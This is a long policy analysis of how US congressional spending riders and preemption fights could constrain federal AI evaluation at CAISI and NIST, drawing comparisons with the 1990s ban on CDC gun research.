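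On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind a court, and after *Loper Bright* the FTC could not count on judges deferring to its interpretation of the law.

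By June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The AP also found no sign that the administration had gone to court, which is inconsistent with the Colorado case. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The Illinois audit bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

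The threats had far less effect on the states than the 1996 budget fight had on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. State legislatures answer to their own voters and raise most of their own money, so they can keep operating if they lose a federal grant. A federal agency depends on Congress for nearly everything, so the same pressure would probably work better on federal AI testers than it has on states.

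### A funding ban to protect state laws

Riders can also protect regulation. On 13 January 2026 Maxine Waters of California, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, offered a one-sentence amendment to a spending bill for 2026. Her *Amendment to the Financial Services and General Government and National Security* (2026) would bar use of the bill's money "to preempt State law with respect to the regulation of artificial intelligence".

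Waters drafted the amendment to fit House rules, so it is phrased as a ban on spending, as precedents require, and covers only money in the same act. That limit would have left large gaps, because the bill funded the White House budget office and the FTC but not the Justice or Commerce Departments. The litigation task force would have kept running on money from the separate Commerce-Justice-Science law, and the broadband program on money provided in 2021.

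The verb "preempt" would also have caused trouble. Strictly speaking, Congress preempts state laws, and agencies and judges then apply what it enacted. The FTC could therefore have claimed that its policy statement only described the effect of existing federal law. A broader ban would have named the activities, such as drafting a statement on preemption, or suing a state or withholding a grant from it because of its AI laws.

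### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

The most serious attempt since then is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the moratorium, released on 4 June 2026. It has not been attached to a must-pass bill. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

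Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in return. Developers of the largest models would have to hire licensed auditors twice a year and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations. But the audit section, too, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for advanced AI, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

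In July, the sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Hung (2026) proposes something similar in a law article, with federal baselines, joint rulemaking and waivers for states. A floor would address the opponents' main objection but give up most of what supporters wanted, because companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

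### The end of 2026 and the new Congress

Congress had not agreed on any of this before the November elections. Bullis reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). But Trump still opposed regulation and the parties were far from a deal, according to Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

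The 2027 defense bill and a replacement for the stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December are the two must-pass bills left before the new Congress meets in January. According to LawAI, the committee drafts of the defense bill address autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's purchases of AI. Republicans still control both chambers, and this is their last chance for at least two years to write the first draft of a preemption clause. The 2025 defense bill showed that such a clause can surface late and without public text. But Democrats can block either bill in the Senate, and they have little reason to give way a few weeks before they take over.

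Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, but not an end to differing state laws. Democratic committee chairs will decide which preemption bills get a vote, so another moratorium without federal safety rules is very unlikely. Democrats could still accept limited preemption in return for federal safety rules that Trump is willing to sign.

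The election also makes funding bans against the administration's AI policy more likely. Jason MacDonald found that Congress tends to use riders when it disagrees with the president, as it will from January. Trump could veto a separate bill to disband the litigation task force, but he would find it harder to veto a year's funding for the Justice Department over one sentence. Republican senators can also hold up a spending bill, so they could ask for riders of their own. The Commerce-Justice-Science bill is the natural place for either side's clause because it funds both the litigation task force and CAISI.

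## How a funding clause could stop federal AI evaluation

CAISI tests AI models that companies submit voluntarily, and no statute establishes it, so Congress could end its work with a short clause. Writing a clause that stopped only CAISI's tests would be harder, because other federal offices also test AI and Congress wants much of that testing to continue.

### Who tests AI models for the government

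The Biden administration announced the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and told it to focus on assessing foreign models and on national security risks, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That September CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier to hijack.

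The developer gets testing by experts who can consult the weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. In return, the government learns what a model can do before it is released to the public.

NIST also evaluates AI outside CAISI. It has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, and in July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Both programs measure performance more than danger, but a loosely worded ban on AI evaluation would cover them.

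The newest federal testing program is mostly outside the Commerce Department. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to create a system for reviewing the most capable models. The system's first part is a classified process that measures a model's cyber abilities and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

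The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and it can help choose those partners.

NIST has a minor role. The three departments had to consult it when they designed the system, but the order does not name it as one of the offices that advise the NSA on which models to cover. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press, but the final order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

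Outsiders know little about how the White House's voluntary AI testing framework works. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

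Four spending bills fund the agencies involved: the defense bill funds the NSA, the homeland security bill funds that department's cybersecurity agency, the financial services bill funds the Treasury, and the Commerce-Justice-Science bill funds NIST. A ban on using money from the Commerce-Justice-Science bill would stop CAISI but would not affect the NSA's work. The government could still measure a model's hacking skills in secret, but it would lose CAISI's published results and its work on biological and chemical risks, which the June order does not cover.

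### CAISI's money

Under the explanatory statement for the 2026 Commerce, Justice and science spending law, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million is for expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. NIST's main research account received $1.2 billion, so the AI minimum is less than 5 percent of the account and the CAISI maximum is less than 1 percent.

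The $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum. The Commerce Department could spend nothing on expanding CAISI and still follow the statement, as long as it spent the money on other AI work at NIST. An administration that disliked the center could therefore deny it expansion money without any rider.

House Republicans have proposed a second stopgap lasting until 31 March, though a dispute over the farm bill could complicate it, according to the lobbying firm Brumidi Group's *Appropriations Update* (2026). A second stopgap would probably leave CAISI's position unchanged into the new Congress, because lawmakers would have to add a ban deliberately, as senators did with the clause on the grants rule.

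The House bill would cut NIST's research account to $1 billion for the full 2027 fiscal year. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that about $725 million of that would remain after the local projects that members have already chosen. The bill's text sets no amount for AI or CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST.

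Another House bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a firmer legal basis by writing it into law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who defended the moratorium on state AI laws. The House science committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June, according to the committee's record. Roll Call (2026) reported that members put off deciding whether to change the funding level.

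The committee also left the center's future powers open. The bill would let the Commerce Department study whether to make the center a separate agency and recommend what authority and funding it should have. The House Science Committee's draft of 16 June 2026 limited the recommendations on authority to additional powers. The committee's 22 June version added "any other change to the authority of the Center", which could include a reduction.

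If H.R. 9363 became law, a later Commerce secretary could not close CAISI by reorganizing the department. But a funding ban would still leave CAISI with a legal duty and no money to carry it out, like the Interior Department in the red-legged frog case. S. 3952, a Senate bill now before Congress, has a subtitle on CAISI and AI testing facilities, and it would be just as vulnerable to a funding ban.

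### No ban on AI testing so far

Congress has not barred CAISI from testing AI, and it funded the center's expansion in 2026. The general provisions in H.R. 8845, the House's 2027 bill, do not mention AI, and the paragraphs that fund NIST, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office put no conditions on AI research.

In the report accompanying that bill, the House committee asked for more AI work. It directed the NSF to prioritize national security research, including AI, and encouraged the agency to study AI's effects on society, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, which lobbies for social science research. The committee also wants the Justice Department's research agency to support a national center for detecting AI-generated evidence, but offered no extra money for it. The committee would cut the NSF's total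 budget by 20 percent.

The closest thing to an AI funding ban so far is Maxine Waters's January 2026 amendment, which was meant to protect state AI laws and would not have affected testing. A ban could still appear in another spending bill or in the final negotiations over this one.

### General clauses that already limit AI testing

Some clauses written for other purposes would restrict parts of federal AI evaluation. The oldest is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that writes the bill. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China. In October 2011 GAO found that the science office had breached the ban and violated the Antideficiency Act by taking part in official talks with China that May. The office had relied on the Justice Department's view that the ban could not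 limit the president's diplomacy.

The House's 2027 version, section 526, would restrict the science office's part in any talks with China on tests for dangerous AI models. The office could take part only after consulting the FBI and certifying that the talks posed no risk of passing on technology or data with security implications, and that they would not knowingly involve officials linked to human rights violations. It would have to send the certification to the appropriations committees 30 days before the talks, with the agenda, main participants and location. Few diplomatic meetings on a fast-moving subject have a settled agenda that early. The office's budget is only about $8 million a year, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper, so it has little spare money or staff for such paperwork.

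The Wolf Amendment does not cover NIST, so CAISI could talk to Chinese scientists, although the Commerce Department would have to report any official travel to China. Section 114 of the House bill would forbid NIST to fund outside research that uses high-performance computers in China. If a university with a NIST contract tested a Chinese chatbot by sending it questions over the internet, the test might use a data center in China and so break the rule. The researchers would have to download the model and run it on American machines, which is possible only if the developer has published it.

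Section 573 would bar agencies from using the bill's money to classify any communication by a "United States person" as misinformation, disinformation or malinformation (true information that people use to cause harm), or to help anyone else do so. A similar clause about an FBI task force, section 221, covers only "constitutionally protected speech", but this part of section 573 has no such limit. Read literally, it would stop an agency from using the bill's money to label a fraudster's fake video disinformation if the fraudster was American.

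That would cause problems for work the same committee wants. A program that detects AI-generated video classifies it as synthetic, not as false, so the research itself should be allowed. But the main reason to detect fake evidence is to stop it from deceiving people, and a government scientist who wrote that in a report might worry about "facilitating" a forbidden label.

The section would also stop agencies from funding or working with groups that "pressure or recommend private companies to censor" lawful speech. AI testers often advise developers to make their models refuse certain requests, and much of what a model might refuse, such as general information about dangerous germs, is legal to publish. CAISI could probably keep working with such testers, since a chatbot's answer does not come from a person, but courts have not settled whether AI output counts as somebody's speech. Tests of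 whether a model helps with biological weapons are unlikely to draw complaints. Tests of whether it spreads election falsehoods or pushes users toward a party would be much riskier for CAISI, which could avoid trouble by leaving them to others.

Congress can also target a White House document. Section 550 would bar agencies from using money from any act to carry out a 2022 memorandum from the White House science office on free public access to federally funded research. A future House could name Executive Order 14409 in the same way, which would stop the voluntary reviews without using the word "testing". The order could not prevent this, since by its own terms it is "subject to the availability of appropriations". The ban would be harder to enforce than usual, because people outside the government have never seen the framework and could not compare an agency's activities with it.

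### One test and four hypothetical clauses

A ban's wording matters most when an agency has to apply it to actual work. Suppose a developer lets CAISI test an unreleased model for three weeks, using tasks that a university team wrote under a NIST contract. CAISI's staff find that the model can break into a simulated hospital network without human help. They would normally tell the developer, alert other agencies, publish a summary after the model's release, and perhaps advise all developers to run the same test.

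The four clauses below are hypothetical. Each follows a type of rider that Congress has passed on another subject.

| Clause | Hypothetical wording | Type of rider it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion ban | None of the funds made available to NIST by this Act may be used to advocate or promote the regulation of artificial intelligence. | Gun research |
| Rule ban | None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to propose, issue or enforce any rule on the development or release of AI models. | Fuel economy, political spending |
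| Release ban | None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to disclose the results of any evaluation of an AI model. | Gun traces |
| Testing ban | No money from this or any other Act may be used to test or evaluate any AI model, or to pay anyone else to do so. | Embryo research |

### If Congress banned promoting regulation

CAISI could lawfully run the whole hospital test under the promotion ban. It could also give the results to the developer and publish them, since reporting that a model can break into a network is not a call for regulation. But staff would have to leave out any sentence urging Congress to require such tests.

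The advice to other developers is less certain. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but legislators sometimes build it into law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, gave companies a legal defense if they followed NIST's framework for managing AI risks. An opponent could argue that any new NIST guide promotes regulation because a state might adopt it. That argument is weak, because Congress keeps asking NIST for voluntary guidance. H.R. 9341, which the science committee also approved 29 to 0, would have NIST write guidelines for preparing federal data for AI. But NIST's managers might still have to answer the argument in writing, possibly while the appropriators were drafting their next budget.

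The university team could finish its contract and publish its test tasks. It could also end its paper with a case for mandatory testing if it wrote that part with private money and on separate time. Many universities would find it simpler to leave that argument out. The clause would not apply to the developer, which could quote CAISI's results when lobbying against regulation.

NIST's managers would be the most likely to hold back, as managers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in the 1990s. CAISI has less money to lose, but its budget is easier to remove. Its managers would probably keep the tests, which developers want, and drop the general advice, which no particular company supports, unless the clause expressly allowed voluntary guidance.

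### If Congress banned AI rules

The rule ban would hardly affect the hospital test because CAISI does not issue rules. CAISI's staff, the university and the developer could continue their work.

The clause would have more effect on another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology and would get $450 million from the same bill. In September 2024 the bureau proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their activities and safety test results to the government. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the export rule. The rule ban would prevent the bureau from bringing back either measure. A sponsor who wanted to protect American companies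 from safety rules might not have intended to stop the government from keeping their models out of China.

The ban could affect CAISI if Congress added "prepare", the most restrictive verb in the fuel economy case, because a test result can be evidence for a rule. While the administration rules out licensing, CAISI could reasonably say that its tests do not prepare a licensing rule. That would be harder to argue under a president who wanted licensing and asked CAISI to work out where the threshold should be.

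Even without the word "prepare", CAISI's lawyers might hesitate if another agency asked for the hospital results to support its own rule on AI models. That agency might be funded by a different bill and free to write the rule, but CAISI would still be using restricted money to help "propose" it. The cautious answer would be to refuse, or to send only what CAISI had already published.

Congress could also write the June order's limit on licensing into a rider. A later president could replace the order, but a clause against spending money on any licensing or preclearance system for AI models would bind that president for as long as Congress renewed it. Its effect would depend on what other laws allowed, because a president would probably need a new statute to create such a system. If Congress passed that statute and then renewed the old rider out of habit, the responsible agency could not spend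 money to use its new powers.

### If Congress banned releasing test results

Staff could run the hospital test under the release ban but might be unable to tell anyone what they found. A short clause would leave lawyers to decide what "disclose" means. They might read it as covering only publication, which would let CAISI still send its findings to the developer and other agencies.

Congress could also copy section 588, the proposed gun trace clause, with its broad definition of "disclose" and its exceptions for police and security agencies. CAISI could then tell the FBI and the NSA about the hospital test, but not the model's developer, the hospitals that might need to protect themselves, or a congressional committee. Developers take part in testing largely to learn about their models' weaknesses, so most would have little reason to continue.

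A ban on publication alone would do less damage to the testing, but the public would have to rely on companies for the results. The developer could announce that government experts had examined its model, and CAISI could not add that the model had broken into the simulated hospital or correct a misleading summary. Companies with poor results would benefit most, since those with good results could publish them anyway.

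The university team could not use its NIST contract to publish the results. It could repeat the test with private money after the model's release, and the Supreme Court's decisions on grant conditions would make it hard for Congress to forbid that. But the team could not repeat the pre-release test without the developer's permission. Outsiders would see results only after the public had the model.

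There are good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and companies will not share unreleased models if they expect their trade secrets to be published. These reasons justify delaying publication and removing technical details, but not withholding the overall result permanently.

The secrecy of the June framework makes CAISI's publications more valuable. The NSA's measurements are classified and the White House has not released the framework's terms, so CAISI is the main federal office that could show the public how it tests for dangerous abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should be able to verify the evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs, not have to accept them on "institutional faith." Under a release ban, the public would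 also have to accept the government's tests without evidence they could verify.

A ban on publishing would probably hurt CAISI's scientists first. Publishing lets researchers check one another's methods and helps them get their next job. Without it, CAISI would find it harder to hire people whom AI companies also want, and staff might leave even if every test remained legal.

### If Congress banned testing

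The testing ban would stop the hospital test immediately. If CAISI was partway through when the clause took effect, staff could not finish analyzing the results, because the work would require spending on salaries and computers. They could still write about AI in general, attend meetings and keep the test tasks they had already paid for. It is less clear whether they could read the developer's own test report, because judging someone else's results might also count as "evaluating" the model.

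The university would lose its contract but could carry on with private money. The developer could hire a private evaluator or go to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release. Neither would fully replace CAISI. Private testers generally lack access to classified information about weapons, which helps evaluators judge whether a model's answer about a germ or toxin is dangerous. The British institute does not work for American agencies and may not tell them what it finds.

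Because the clause covers money from "any other Act", it would also stop the NSA from measuring cyber abilities under the June order. The Justice Department objected that the Wolf Amendment interfered with the president's constitutional powers, and the president might make the same objection here, citing national security. The argument would be stronger for tests of a foreign military's AI than for tests of an American company's chatbot. Until the dispute was resolved, employees would still have to decide whether to risk violating the Antideficiency Act.

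The clause would affect far more than dangerous models. NIST would have to stop testing face recognition software, and the Pentagon could not check whether an AI system for its own aircraft worked. The clause would also apply to NSF grants. Computer scientists routinely test AI models in their papers, so a literal reading would end most federally funded research on machine learning, even though the bill's drafters want the NSF to prioritize AI.

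The testing ban could also block government purchases of AI. Section 514 of the House bill would stop the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and the NSF from buying important computer systems until they have assessed the risk of espionage or sabotage. If the system was an AI model, the ban might forbid part of that assessment, in which case the agency could not lawfully buy it.

For these reasons a competent drafter would narrow the clause, for instance by forbidding only tests for "dangerous capabilities". The clause would then no longer cover the face recognition program, but staff would have to guess which abilities counted as dangerous. A criminal could misuse the ability to find flaws in software, but a hospital could use it to protect its own systems. The June order set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and the agencies running it may need to know how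 well an AI model can do that job.

A simpler clause could name CAISI and bar the use of the bill's money "for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or any successor". The words "or any successor" would matter because H.R. 9363 would rename the center. Section 575 of the House bill uses a similar phrase to cover any rule that replaces a 2024 Commerce Department regulation on firearms export licenses.

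The Commerce Department might then try to move the testers to another NIST laboratory. Section 505 of the House bill would require it to notify the appropriations committees 30 days before it reorganized an office or moved more money or staff into an activity that Congress had restricted. It would also have to give notice before shifting more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever was less, into an existing program. The committees would therefore learn of any serious attempt to rebuild CAISI elsewhere in time to object.

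Another way around a clause that covered only the Commerce-Justice-Science bill would be for the NSA to hire NIST's testers with defense money, since federal agencies may pay one another for services. Section 512 of the House bill would not prevent this, because it limits transfers of the bill's money to other agencies, not payments from them. But the NSA would have to cover every cost of the work, including salaries and computers. The arrangement would also fail if the clause covered money from "any other Act" or named an office that included the testers. The NSA would decide what to test and what to publish, and it has kept its own AI measurements classified.

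## How far the comparison with gun research holds for AI

The fear that Congress could do to AI safety what it did to gun research rests on four premises:

1. Congress could enact a clause against AI evaluation or safety research.
2. AI safety research depends on federal money, as much gun research did.
3. Researchers and officials would give up more work than the clause forbade.
4. A delay would cost more in AI than it did in earlier cases.

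Each is partly true. The second is the weakest, and the first depends heavily on the kind of clause.

### Whether Congress would pass such a clause

Most proposed riders fail. For fiscal year 2026, President Trump and congressional Republicans sought more than 140 of them in a package of three spending bills, including the Commerce-Justice-Science bill that funds CAISI. The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott's *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package* lists them and reports that none survived. (Scott is a Virginia Democrat.)

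Two clauses on that list resemble what an opponent of AI testing might write. One would have cut off money for the Center of Excellence in Climate Change at NIST, the agency that also houses CAISI. The other would have barred spending to "study, prepare, propose, or adopt" new executive restrictions on guns, whereas even the fuel economy rider did not include "study".

The final law mostly supports the Democrats' account. None of the clauses on their Commerce-Justice-Science list appears among the 44 general provisions for those agencies printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Republican appropriators likewise promised "no poison pills", meaning riders that would cost a bill the other party's votes, in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Conferenced CJS, E&W, and Interior Bills* (2026). The House passed the package 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal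 Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

But the claim that no rider survived is true only of new riders. In the same statement, Republicans announced that they had kept "legacy riders" on abortion and guns. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* names three of the gun clauses, which limit the government's power to require export licenses and to refuse certain imports. The marijuana and China clauses also stayed. Picon (2026), in *Takeaways from Congress' latest spending package*, found that the Interior part of the package still exempted farms from some greenhouse gas reporting and kept the sage grouse off the endangered species list. Streater (2025), in *House Republicans target BLM sage grouse protection plans*, described the ban on listing the sage grouse as long-standing.

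A new ban on AI testing would have to get past negotiators who rejected a long list of other new bans. Once enacted, though, it would have the same advantage as the sage grouse clause, an existing rider that those negotiators carried over.

One year's negotiations are also weak evidence. At least seven of the clauses that Democrats removed in January 2026 are back in H.R. 8845, the House bill for 2027, including those on gun parts, misinformation and public access to research. Sponsors lose nothing by trying again, and some new riders pass. In March 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House, Congress barred the Department of Veterans Affairs from reporting veterans to the gun background check system solely because someone else managed their benefits, unless a judge had found them dangerous. The grants clause of September 2026 became law under a Republican Congress and president.

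MacDonald counted 105 riders against regulations in 21 years, a base rate of about five new ones a year across the whole government. Republicans sought more than 140 riders of all kinds in three bills in one year. The two counts measure different things, but they suggest that only a small fraction of proposed riders succeed.

### Who would want it

A rider needs a sponsor who cares about it more than its opponents do. The gun clause had the National Rifle Association, which wanted CDC's work on guns to stop and whose members voted on the issue. AI companies have plenty of money but no comparable membership. According to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the companies' main political fund, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered in November, in South Carolina, while funds that favor safety rules did well.

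The companies also have few objections to CAISI, whose tests are voluntary and useful to them. According to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, AI companies were among two dozen signers of a 2025 letter asking Congress to give NIST more money. Industry lobbying has concentrated on state laws and licensing, so a ban on federal AI rules would find a sponsor much more easily than a ban on testing.

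Support for testing crosses party lines. One sign is the House science committee's 29-to-0 vote for CAISI. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also wanted AI legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

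Polls are weaker evidence because they rarely measure how many people would change their vote over an issue. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. But polls have also found for years that roughly nine in ten Americans want background checks on all gun sales, and Congress has not required them.

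The November elections make a ban on testing less likely for at least two years. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Trump can still veto legislation, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, but to get a ban enacted he would need Democrats to accept it in exchange for something else.

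CAISI is a poor target for a rider partly because it cannot make anyone do anything. The risk of a rider could grow if supporters of regulation succeed. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign it. If it became law, developers would face tests they could not refuse, and some would have the same motive to seek a rider that carmakers had in 1995.

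### Who pays for AI safety research

In the mid-1990s CDC was one of very few large funders of public health research on guns. AI safety has many more funders, and several spend more than CAISI does. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute puts its budget at about £66 million a year. It also leads the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose backers include companies and the Canadian government.

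| Funder or program | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CDC research on guns, before the rider | $2.6 million | Yearly, mid-1990s |
| CAISI, for expansion | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| All AI research and measurement at NIST | $55 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource | $30 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's call for safety research | $40 million | 2025 |
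| Alignment Project | £15 million | 2025 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Yearly |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Much of NIST's AI money pays for work on performance and standards, and the National AI Research Resource gives academics shared computing power and data for all kinds of research.

The table also leaves out the largest spenders, because no leading AI company publishes a separate safety budget. A hypothetical team of 50 researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would cost a company five times CAISI's expansion money, which the leading companies could easily afford.

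Company funding has its own risk, because a company can drop a line of research faster than Congress can ban one. In 2023 OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, but it dissolved the team the following year.

Some AI safety research would continue under a funding ban. Anyone with an internet connection can test a public chatbot, and anyone with enough computing power can study a model whose developer has published it. Gun researchers, by contrast, needed hospital records, police data and expensive surveys, some of which the government controlled.

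### What only the government can do

Federal testers have three possible advantages over private ones: secret information, early access to models, and independence from the companies.

AI safety testing depends most on secret information when it concerns nuclear weapons. Federal law treats much information about designing them as classified from the moment it is created, so a company's staff can't lawfully check whether a chatbot's answer reveals something important. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. A foundation could not have replaced the government in this work. But a ban confined to the Commerce-Justice-Science spending bill would not have affected the project, because a different bill funds the Energy Department.

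Early access is a smaller advantage, because private evaluators and the British institute get it too. But federal testers have found flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. Combined, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A skilled private team might also have found them.

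Independence is harder to judge. Private evaluators depend on companies for access, and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. CAISI's staff don't work for a developer or an investor, but they do work for the president, whose Commerce Department rewrote their mission in 2025. The department told them to assess both American and foreign systems, and in their first major report afterward they found that a Chinese company's models were worse than American ones. The finding may well be right, but people outside the United States have reason to want a second opinion.

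Universities depend on the NSF, which pays for many of the graduate students whom companies, foundations and CAISI later hire. Trump asked Congress to cut the NSF by 55 percent for 2027, to $3.96 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House bill would provide $7 billion and the Senate draft about $8.83 billion.

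Budget cuts may therefore threaten AI safety research more than riders. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that the House bill would cut NIST's research, excluding local projects, by $119 million, about twelve times the most CAISI could receive for expansion. Congress rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work in the final 2026 law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*.

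The U.S. government has money for AI in general. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to bring AI into scientific research, even as its total research spending was set to fall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). But using AI to do science is different from checking whether AI is safe, and a rider could stop that checking without cutting funding for AI-assisted science.

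### Whether researchers would hold back

Three recent cases suggest that they would, and none of them involved a rider.

In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new terms to the outside organizations that worked with its AI Safety Institute. The new terms no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from its partners. NIST also dropped its request for tools to label AI-generated content and trace its origin, and asked its partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

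The partners were mostly companies and universities that had joined voluntarily, and they remained free to study fairness with their own money. NIST's staff were responding to a new administration, not obeying a law, and the testing for dangerous abilities continued under a new name. The case is good evidence that officials will drop terms and politically awkward subjects without an order from Congress, but poor evidence that they would stop testing.

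The second case went further. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. Within days it canceled several hundred grants on misinformation and other subjects the administration disliked, such as diversity. The policy followed an executive order Trump signed on taking office.

House Republicans wanted to put a similar policy into law. The House Appropriations Committee advertised a clause against "classifying speech as misinformation" in its summary of the 2026 Commerce-Justice-Science bill. *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider*, from the office of Rep. Bobby Scott, records that negotiators removed a similar clause from the defense bill. Democrats defeated both, but the grants were already gone. A scientist planning a study of AI-generated propaganda in 2026 faced no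 funding ban but still had good reason to choose another topic.

The last case is the Stanford Internet Observatory, which was part of a private university. It studied how false stories and abuse spread online, and during the 2020 election it helped run a project that reported misleading posts to social media companies. Republicans accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed its records, and a conservative legal group sued its researchers. In June 2024 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down after spending millions of dollars on legal costs. The founding director had already left, and the university had not renewed the research manager's contract.

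Stanford denied that outside pressure led it to close the observatory, and said the founding grants were running out. Pressure and funding probably both played a part, since donors and managers have less reason to renew a program that attracts subpoenas. Two weeks after the *Platformer* report, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a related censorship lawsuit lacked standing to sue, but the ruling came too late to help the observatory. The University of Washington, which was a partner in the election project and faced much of the same pressure, kept its research center open.

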